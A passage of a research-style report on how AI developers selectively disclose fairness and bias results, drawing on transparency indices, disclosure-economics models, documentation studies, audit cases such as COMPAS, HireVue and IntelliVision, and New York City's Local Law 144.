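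Some of the fall in the bias column could come from developers new to the sample. Only seven of the models date from 2021 and 74 from 2024, and if the later ones came from developers who had never reported much, the average would drop even if no developer had changed its reporting. Comparisons within one company avoid this problem. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, its language models of 2022 and 2023, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These declines are better evidence of a real change than the overall average, and they occurred at companies that had already shown they could run and publish such tests.

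### What developers said in interviews

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models, for 45 to 90 minutes each, in September 2025. One person at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." This person also said that developers often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business figures, or "if regulation forces us."

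The remark about downplaying bias is the study's most direct evidence of motive, but it is ambiguous. A company can downplay bias by running fewer tests, by moving the results to the back of a report, or by not publishing them, and only the last could be selective reporting. Another interviewee came closer to describing selective reporting, but was talking about environmental costs. This person said that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

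Others gave more innocent explanations. One said that bias depends so much on context that no proper tests exist, and another cited a shortage of research staff. An interviewee also argued that companies worry more about toxic output than about bias because it fits how they manage reputational risk. That would explain why developers covered sensitive content, including hate speech, most consistently. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the remark about the political climate, which implies that companies see talking about bias as a risk in itself.

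The anonymous interviews establish that some people inside companies know about the topic and deliberately say less about it, but ten interviews cannot show how common any of these motives is. Nobody in the published excerpts described suppressing a bad bias result.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on openness more broadly, giving one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their rules for users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

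The scoring method changed each year, so these three numbers do not form a proper trend. In 2023, the researchers scored ten companies on already public information. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Those companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the increase. For 2025, the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for 6 of the 13 companies they scored. A company could therefore have lost points in 2025 without withdrawing any information.

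Some companies, however, withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. We can see this change only because Wan and colleagues asked the same question in both years. A similar record for fairness tests would reveal which tests developers quietly drop.

The index is of little use for that purpose. The 2023 and 2024 editions covered whether a company had evaluated unintended risks such as bias, but not how each group fared. IBM's score of 95 in 2025, the highest ever, is therefore weak evidence about its fairness results. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, a problem that affects fairness results too. BBQ's questions have been public since 2022, so a model may do well on them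 partly because it was trained on them.

### How often a second party reports the same test

If someone else has run the same test on the same model, readers can compare the results and may notice when a developer has left one out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel et al., 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark covered.

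The only party to report a result was often not the developer, because much of the data came from public leaderboards and outside testing projects. Results reported only by developers made up 15.1% of results on benchmarks that test AI agents, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. When a developer leaves out a safety result, an outsider has sometimes published one. But with no second result to compare, a reader cannot tell whether the outsider's figure is typical of the model.

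Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organization had published scores on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. They also report a much lower rate, 7.2%, across all combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporter. They do not explain the gap between the two rates in detail, but many of those combinations may not have had scores on the same metric to compare.

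The threshold also doesn't allow for chance. If two laboratories each test the same model on 200 questions of their own, and its true accuracy is 80%, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about a fifth of the time, even if both do everything properly. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look more closely and not a sign that a developer has exaggerated.

Readers usually can't look more closely, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how randomly the model picks its words. Changing that setting alone moved Vladimirova and colleagues' memo results across a 5% threshold. Developers reported these settings least often. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none.

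## Studies of the people who write and read the documents

A developer benefits from leaving a bad fairness result off a model card only if readers think better of the model than they would have after seeing the result. If readers assume that anything missing is bad, leaving results out is pointless. Economists and human-computer interaction researchers have studied how readers interpret omissions and why authors make them, mostly on a small scale.

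### Why silence might give a developer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that sellers who know more than their customers will reveal nearly everything. Suppose every developer has run the same fairness test, which gives a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and all scores are equally likely. Developers can withhold their scores but can't lie about them, and each wants readers to think as well of its model as possible.

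If nobody published a score, readers would assume 0.5 for every model. Developers with scores above 0.5 would then publish them. The average score of the remaining developers would be 0.25, and once readers realized this, anyone above 0.25 would want to publish too. The next average would be 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. This process, which economists call unraveling, would deter selective reporting without a template, an audit or a law.

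Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that unraveling stops early if readers can't tell whether a developer has a score, because a developer with a bad score can pass for one that never ran the test.

Let q be the share of developers with a score, and suppose those with scores below a threshold t keep quiet. Two kinds of developer are then silent. Those that never ran the test make up 1 − q of all developers, and their models would average 1/2. Those with a low score make up qt, and their models average t/2. A reader who sees no score should therefore estimate

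[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer with a score of exactly t gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The table gives the solution for four values of q.

| Developers with a score (q) | Developers hide scores below (t) | Silent developers, as a share of all | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
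| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In this model, when half of developers have a score, those with the worst 41% of scores hide them. Readers aren't fooled on average, because they correctly lower their estimate for every silent developer to 0.41. But they can't tell which silent developers are hiding a low score, so a developer with a score of 0.05 benefits from being rated at 0.41.

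The first row probably comes closest to describing Hugging Face, where readers can infer little about any one uploader from a blank. The largest AI developers belong nearer the bottom of the table, so a missing result from one of them should worry readers more.

If developers truthfully answered the question "Did you run this test?", the unraveling would restart. Readers would know that a developer who answered yes but gave no score was hiding one, and would assume the worst, so nearly every developer with a score would publish it. The model card template has no such question for fairness tests. The datasheet template has a similar question, about whether anyone has analyzed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it.

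Requiring developers to say whether they ran the test would also make testing less attractive. Without that requirement, a developer that runs the test can publish a good score and hide a bad one. If half of developers have a score, readers then rate tested models at 0.59 on average and untested ones at 0.41. If everyone had to answer truthfully, both averages would be 0.5. A developer that expected a bad score, or didn't want to pay for the test, could skip it and honestly answer no.

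A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a developer that ran the test in 108 versions and published the best score from one that ran it once. Both would answer yes and give a score. To tell them apart, readers would need to know how many versions each had tried.

### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Both arguments assume that readers draw the right conclusion when information is left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple game. Senders had private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then acted on what they had or hadn't been told.

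The senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were too trusting when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

Even a moderate number of trusting readers can stop the unraveling. Suppose every developer has a score, and those with scores below a threshold t stay silent. Half of readers assume that a silent developer is average (0.5), and the other half correctly work out that silent developers average t/2. A silent developer then gets an average rating of 0.25 + t/4. Setting this equal to t gives t = 1/3, so a third of developers would hide their scores even though readers know they have them.

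Readers of model cards probably do worse than the receivers in this game. Receivers knew exactly what kind of information a sender could disclose, but a reader has to think of a missing fairness result before becoming suspicious about it. Readers also seldom get the feedback that made receivers more skeptical, because a result that a developer leaves out rarely turns up later.

### What engineers notice with a datasheet

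Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in a dataset. Boyd recruited the 23 participants through a machine learning meetup, personal referrals and online forums. They had 3.5 years' experience on average, and eight were students.

Boyd asked participants to imagine that a chain of jewelry stores wanted a system to detect faces, recognize repeat offenders and spot suspicious behavior. They had about 25 minutes to decide, while thinking aloud, whether and how to use a set of photographs for the system. Everyone got the same 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 89% showed people who appeared to be white and 71% showed people who appeared to be men. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet, which stated that the data came from a heavily white and male source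 and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented to the use of their photographs.

Boyd then interviewed the participants, beginning with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when they first mentioned an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
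| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the eleven participants who had the datasheet opened it, and the one who didn't was the only one of them who never mentioned an ethical issue. Four people first noticed a problem while reading the datasheet. Four participants considered replacing the dataset altogether, all of whom had the datasheet.

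These results are encouraging but weak. If the datasheet had no effect, a difference at least as large as 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 would occur by chance about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Most of the difference came from issues other than unequal representation. Five people with the datasheet and four without it raised biased training data unprompted. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds anyway. Every participant without a datasheet named an ethical issue by the end of the interview, so asking engineers about ethics may work about as well as giving them a document.

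The main limitation of Boyd's experiment for studying selective reporting is that it only tested whether readers respond to a problem that the datasheet disclosed. Testing whether they notice an omission would have required a second datasheet that left the problem out.

A few remarks in the transcripts are relevant to omissions. One participant noticed that the datasheet mentioned deleted images without explaining why they were deleted, and worried that the deletions had introduced bias. But the same person had earlier taken the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns about the data. If other readers think this way, even a selective document could make them less suspicious.

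Another participant skipped much of the datasheet as irrelevant to the task, then reached the question of whether anyone had analyzed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." This is one person's reaction, but it suggests that an explicit no can get the attention of a reader who would have skipped a blank answer.

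### Prompting authors while they write

Authors can also leave things out because nobody reminded them. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, first examined what authors wrote without help. They gathered 132 documents: 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 descriptions of GitHub models that didn't mention model cards. One researcher answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each document.

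More than half of the documents lacked 18 of the 22 kinds of information. About 35% discussed bias or ethics at all, including only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support the discussion. Company cards scored highest on 11 of the 22 questions, but they could be superficial too. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model. This doesn't guarantee fairness, because other data can indirectly reveal a person's race or sex. The card didn't describe any check on whether the approach had worked.

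Bhat and colleagues thought encouragement would work better during a model's development than afterwards, so they built DocML. It runs inside a computational notebook, a file in which data scientists write code, see its output and keep notes. DocML adds a panel with the sections of a model card. It shows a short explanation when the user points at a section's title, links to examples of good cards, and lists any empty sections when the user exports the card. Users can also link each section to the code it describes.

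They tried the tool on 16 people who had used notebooks and shared at least one model. All 16 learned about model cards beforehand, and a random half got DocML. Each person received a notebook and an incomplete card, then spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks:

1. choosing between two models and completing the card for the chosen one,
2. building a new model from the same data and updating the card.

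Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, such as that the model used race and ethnicity, compared with none of the eight without it. A difference this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time if the tool had no effect. One of the three had a technical problem and could not use DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool probably had little influence on that person's card. The researchers acknowledged that their study could not measure the effect of reminders well, because they had just told both groups about model cards.

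The researchers had also planted three errors in the card, without telling participants. The card contradicted the notebook on the software library, the model's settings and the description of the data. Participants without DocML corrected 10 of their 24 errors, and those with it corrected 9 of 24. Both groups left more than half uncorrected, although they had the notebook open and the task included checking the card's quality. They were short of time, and some may have noticed errors that they didn't fix. Still, readers of a published card are usually in a worse position to detect such errors, because they have only the card.

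DocML's check for empty sections would not stop selective reporting either, because a section that gives only the flattering results is not empty.

### Why fields stay blank

Interviews are better than experiments at explaining what authors were thinking. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. Between two interviews, they asked each person to answer 51 datasheet questions on a form about a dataset they had recently used. They did this to give everyone some experience to talk about, not to judge the datasheet itself.

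Participants often mentioned a lack of time and reward. "My job is to ship stuff," said one data scientist. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Another participant thought that one-line answers would be enough to get the form done "and still be okay". Most people answered only the first part of a question and ignored the request for details that followed. This matters for selective reporting because most of the datasheet's requests for explanations are in the second part, and a reader who gets only a "yes" or "no" has little to check.

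Some participants did not understand why a question was being asked. Few connected the questions with fairness or other ethical concerns until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. When the form asked about features of the data that might lead to unfair treatment, one called the question too broad and another replied that they could not predict the future. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used. A later reader might assume that such an answer followed a careful assessment, though the participant may have spent a few seconds on it.

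Ten of the 14 participants had chosen data that arrived continuously, which the datasheet was not designed for, and several were unsure what counted as one dataset. Participants also wrote mainly for themselves, and many left terms undefined that an outsider would not know. One complained that colleagues glanced at existing documentation and then arranged a meeting to ask questions anyway. People outside the company cannot fill gaps in the documentation this way.

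These habits extend beyond one company. Heger and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 60% of data scientists expected others to reuse their datasets, yet between a quarter and a third did not label the columns. Those who omitted labels were probably not trying to protect their reputations.

The evidence about legal and reputational caution is thinner and mixed. For one software engineer, caution was a reason to write more, in the hope that datasheets would protect colleagues who feared a disciplinary committee if they used data wrongly. The data scientist who disliked paperwork objected to speculating about how a dataset might harm people and wanted to list only its approved uses. This could have been caution about liability or simple impatience.

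The same data scientist admitted that the profession can "fall short in terms of documenting known bias in a dataset." No one else quoted in the study came closer to saying that authors leave out problems they know about, but the data scientist gave no reason. The study was also unlikely to find authors hiding problems from the public, because 12 of the 14 participants described datasets that only their own company used and so had little public embarrassment to fear.

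Some of the engineers in Boyd's experiment were more open about pressure at work. One said that it was "important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job", and several would have taken their concerns to the company's lawyers. Another was always looking for bias, partly because a racist or sexist system could lose a company customers. Fear of bad publicity can be a reason to test a model thoroughly, but also a reason to keep a bad result inside the company. Some of the ten developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed implied the latter when they talked about protecting their companies' image.

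How to improve the documents depends on which explanation applies. More time, simpler questions and tools such as DocML can help an author who is busy or confused. An author who would rather not publish a bad result needs an incentive to do so, which better users' guides or templates do not provide. Readers have not provided much incentive either, judging by the trial in which fuller cards on 42 models had at best an uncertain effect on downloads.

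### The missing experiment

None of these experiments or interviews measured whether authors withhold fairness results they have seen. Jin and colleagues studied people who had a reason to hide information, but the information was part of a game and unrelated to fairness. Boyd and the DocML team used realistic documents, but their participants had no stake in making a dataset or model look good.

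Researchers could combine the two designs. They could give each participant a notebook containing a completed fairness test with a bad result, ask for a model card, and offer a bonus if readers rate the model highly. Some participants would get a blank page, some the ordinary template, and some a template with a question about which tests were run. Because the researchers would know every result, they could count how many participants left the bad one out. They could then show the cards to a second set of participants and count how many noticed the omission.

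Such an experiment would need far more people than the earlier ones, such as the DocML study, which had eight. If 50% of authors hid the result when given a blank page and 30% hid it when given a template, the researchers would need about 93 authors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

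## Public fairness claims that outsiders checked

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, so the best evidence about real companies comes from cases where outsiders checked a company's public claims about fairness. The four well-documented cases involve a risk score for criminal defendants, software that guesses gender from photographs, an automated job interview and a face recognition system. None of these disputes began with a model card, so the question is whether a completed card or datasheet would have revealed the problem.

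### COMPAS

In 2016, ProPublica's journalists compared COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who reoffended within two years. They treated every score above "low risk" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: labeled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: labeled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
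| Precision: reoffended, among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the first two rows. The third row, calculated from the unrounded error rates and the share of each group that reoffended, is close to equal across groups. Northpointe, now called equivant, relied on this kind of comparison in *Response to ProPublica*, where it said it "unequivocally rejects" the charge.

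ProPublica acknowledged in reply that the higher-risk label was right about 60% of the time for both groups. It argued that this accuracy matters to the judges who use the score, whereas defendants care about being wrongly labeled as future criminals. COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, and the rates in the table imply about 35% for white defendants, so the score also failed statistical parity.

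Because ProPublica had published its data, others could check its work. Northpointe pointed out overlapping dates in one analysis, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded the error but said it affected four of 10,985 defendants, too few to change the result. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious mistake. ProPublica had mishandled a cut-off date and so included too many people who reoffended. Correcting this lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

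The correction lowers precision but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. By Chouldechova's equation, a precision of 60% would fall to about 51%. ProPublica's mistake therefore made COMPAS look better on the metric that Northpointe preferred, although this does not show whether precision was equal for the two groups.

When base rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy both sides' fairness criteria, so this was a dispute over metrics. It does not establish selective reporting, which would require evidence that Northpointe had calculated the error rates by race and left them out because of the results.

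A model card with all the error rates that Mitchell and colleagues recommended, broken down by race, would have put both sides' figures in one table. But Northpointe could also have written a card that reported only precision and gave a respectable reason for the choice. A datasheet for the test data could have shown that it recorded race and reoffending, so readers would have known that error rates could be compared across races.

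### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of parliament. The highest error rate they found was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women | Overall error rate |
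|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Face++ | Yes | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points | Fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points |
| Amazon | No | 31.37% | 8.66% |
| Kairos | No | 22.50% | 6.60% |

The three named companies had all started at 34.7% or lower, and each improved by at least 17.7 points, so all three must have ended at about 17% or lower. Both newcomers did worse than that. Raji and Buolamwini also found that the named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit.

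Public naming probably contributed to this. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Raji said that the first study had named companies to start a public conversation. But the comparison is not an experiment. Nobody had published earlier results for Amazon and Kairos on these photographs, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so some of their progress may have been specific to portraits of politicians.

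The follow-up measured whether the models improved, not whether the companies began to publish results by group. Outside testing could also encourage companies to publish those results, because leaving a bad result off a model card is less useful if someone else is likely to publish it. This works only for models that outsiders can run, and only if people care about the result. Raji thought the public could grasp bias in face recognition more easily than bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates, and called it "a bit sad that we rely so much on public outcry." In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still struggled to understand such audits' real-world effects.

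A completed model card would have revealed the gap if it had given results for each combination of skin type and gender. To calculate those results, a company needed photographs labeled for both. Buolamwini and Gebru made such a set themselves, and any of these large companies could have done the same.

### HireVue's commissioned audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In January 2021, the company announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (HireVue, 2021). The press release quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the case ORCAA had examined "representative".

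The quotation is accurate, but the press release left out the qualifications in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). ORCAA wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It considered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the custom ones HireVue builds to predict outcomes such as a client's sales. It also relied on HireVue's account of which improvements the company had already made.

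ORCAA worked mainly from HireVue's documents and from interviews with staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It reported that every assessment met the main US legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. That standard includes the four-fifths rule for comparing groups' pass rates.

ORCAA did not publish a pass rate for any group. The only pair of rates in its report, 75% for men and 70% for women, is an invented example with a ratio of 0.93. HireVue's procedure treats a ratio above 0.8 between two groups' pass rates, in a large enough sample, as no evidence of a practically significant difference. An assessment that passed 75% of men and 61% of women would still meet that test, with a ratio of 0.81. Readers of the audit therefore know that HireVue's assessments met the threshold, but not by how much.

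HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, often because the answers were very short. Minority candidates gave such answers more often, so they were overrepresented among these videos. HireVue then had the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap in how often each group went to a human. ORCAA did not report how those candidates scored afterwards. Those figures matter because, if the algorithm gives a low mark to short answers such as "I don't know", the change may have moved the gap from human review rates to scores.

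In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit. He objected that ORCAA had neither analyzed HireVue's data independently nor tested its models, and that HireVue required a nondisclosure agreement to see the report. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, who runs a body that certifies AI auditors, called such reports "a consulting gig" and not audits.

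HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, answered the critics in The Markup. She said that HireVue had made the report available, that the press release had specified the scenario, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case. She also said that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access and that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. O'Neil said she could not comment.

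Most of this reply is fair. The press release did mention early-career candidates, and ORCAA confirmed that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case. But the reply doesn't justify the word "representative", which ORCAA had specifically warned against. Zuloaga (2021) had also used the word in *Industry leadership* on the day of the announcement. The audit still had some value. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, noted that it raised real concerns about accents and short answers, and considered HireVue a pioneer for commissioning it.

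HireVue's press release quoted a favorable sentence from the audit but left out the caveats, which remained in the audit, where fewer people would read them. Critics noticed because they could compare the two documents. A completed model card would have identified the test data and included results for each group, which neither document did.

Engler contrasted HireVue's audit with a more thorough one of Pymetrics, another hiring company, by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers examined seven models, had access to data and source code, and kept the right to publish, but they did not disclose specific bias statistics for the finished models either.

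Companies can also publish good audits and keep bad ones private, because nondisclosure agreements almost always cover commissioned audits, The Markup found. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, had turned down work when clients demanded to review her findings before release. O'Neil said that she most often lost jobs because lawyers feared the company would lose its "plausible deniability" if she found a problem that it couldn't fix. HireVue wrote in its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) that it routinely commissions outside audits. Readers would need a list of all those audits to know whether the published ones are typical.

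Disability remains hard to check, and ORCAA had noted that HireVue often lacked data on it. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union filed claims in March 2025 for a deaf Native American woman who was denied a promotion at the software company Intuit. She alleged that HireVue's tool lacked some subtitles and could not transcribe her speech accurately.

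### IntelliVision

IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems. Between late 2018 and early 2024, its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged these claims in December 2024 (*In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.*).

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim of zero bias. In 2019, 2022 and 2023, the company had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests face recognition systems and publishes the results. In NIST's tests, the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company had trained its software on pictures of only about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those pictures.

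Of the four cases, IntelliVision's comes closest to selective reporting. The company had submitted the algorithms, so it presumably knew about the unfavorable results. But the FTC accused it of making false or unsupported claims, not of concealing results, and the company settled before any court tested the allegations.

Anyone could easily have found the contradiction by comparing the website with NIST's results. Yet the claims stayed online for years after the first test, so publishing the results evidently did not deter this company. IBM and Microsoft reacted much faster to Gender Shades, possibly because a study that names three famous companies attracts much more attention than a line in a long table of algorithms.

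The case also raised the question of what "bias" means. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) refused to define an unbiased system as one with equal error rates. He wrote that other definitions might consider the developers' intentions or how hard they had tried to avoid disparities. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so it had to support every meaning that a reasonable customer might assume. By this reasoning, a vague claim is riskier than a precise one. The flattering card for the hiring model leaves out the difference in precision, but it would probably be safe because it claims only that the model satisfies equalized odds.

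The FTC made its order final in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0. IntelliVision may not misrepresent how its software performs for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and may not claim a lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the FTC listed what the company must record about that testing:

- the dates and results of all tests, and the methods used
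- the source and number of the images, and of the people in them
- any changes made to the images, such as to the lighting
- any demographic and skin tone information collected
- anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results"

The FTC's order against IntelliVision lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and the FTC put the maximum penalty at $51,744 per violation. The order requires records of every test and of contrary evidence, which the model card template lacks. But the company keeps these records for the FTC, not the public, and the duty appears to cover only tests that support a claim. If IntelliVision makes no claims about bias, it may have nothing to record.

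The IntelliVision order appears to have survived a change in policy. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that the agency first canceled an order under the plan that December, one against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* lists the IntelliVision order as in force. That order may be less vulnerable because it concerns the company's own advertising, whereas the FTC, when it canceled the Rytr order, objected to condemning a product for how people might misuse it.

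A truthful datasheet would have corrected the claim about millions of faces, because the template includes a question about how many items the dataset contains. A truthful model card would have had to include error rates for each group, some of which NIST had already measured. But a company willing to advertise zero bias without evidence might have left those fields blank or repeated the claim in them.

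### Which cases come to light

None of these outsiders took a fairness figure from a model card and tried to reproduce it. Kadasi and colleagues came closer when they retested 500 models from Hugging Face, but they measured overall performance. NIST runs a standing outside test of face recognition, and Singal reported that gaps between groups persisted in its latest results (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026). For most other kinds of model, nobody routinely repeats the developer's fairness tests.

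HireVue and IntelliVision were challenged over promotional claims, and Northpointe was defending a product against criticism. Developers may be more careful when they write a model card for technical readers, or less careful because journalists and regulators are less likely to read it.

Outsiders could investigate these four cases because they had court records, software they could run, an audit report or NIST's results. They have no such evidence when a company gets a bad result from its private hiring data. Engler gives the example of Amazon, which discovered that its tool for analyzing resumes was biased against women and eventually shut it down. Amazon did not make this public, and a Reuters reporter uncovered it only a few years later.

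These cases can't show how common selective reporting is. Nobody knows how many companies have hidden a bad fairness result, or how many fairness claims outsiders have checked and confirmed, since confirmations would rarely make the news.

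## Laws that require fairness results or documentation to be disclosed

IntelliVision can avoid having to keep test records by making no claims about bias, and the writer of a voluntary model card can leave any section blank. A law could remove both options by requiring every company in an industry to publish the same kinds of results. New York City tried this with hiring software, and several teams have studied the effects.

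### New York City's Local Law 144

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers and employment agencies may use software to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results on their website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives 5 July 2023 as the date the detailed rules took effect.

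Those rules, in the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), specify which metric must be reported. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The hiring model from earlier sections selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so group B's impact ratio is 32 ÷ 50 = 0.64. An employer using that model would have to publish the ratio, both selection rates and the number of applicants in each group. The flattering card would not meet this requirement because it gave only true and false positive rates.

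The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In a worked example in the rules, women have a ratio of 0.98 compared with men, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. The only ratio below the four-fifths rule of thumb is for a combined group, Native American women, at 0.79. But the example includes only 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

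An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up less than 1%. An auditor could use this exception to omit the worst result, but the summary must still give the auditor's reason, the group's size and its selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio with one division.

The metric is a bigger limitation. It is a form of statistical parity, and the law does not require error rates, so a tool can get a perfect ratio of 1.00 while making far more mistakes about one group than another.

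For tools that give scores, the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the employer does not have to publish that figure.

### What employers can still choose

The rules let an employer choose the data, within limits. An employer with three years of its own records may use those alone or combine them with records from other employers that use the same tool. If the tool does badly on the employer's own applicants, the combined results may look better. An employer without enough records may use test data made for the purpose, but must explain how the auditor obtained them.

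The employer also only has to publish the most recent audit. If it disliked the result of its first audit, it could commission a second before using the tool and publish that one. The publication rules do not require it to mention the first.

The auditor cannot have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

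The most important choice an employer makes is deciding, before any audit, whether the law applies to its software. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use the same tool, and one can decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters give the score slightly less weight, which people outside the company cannot easily check.

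### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices of the kind employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

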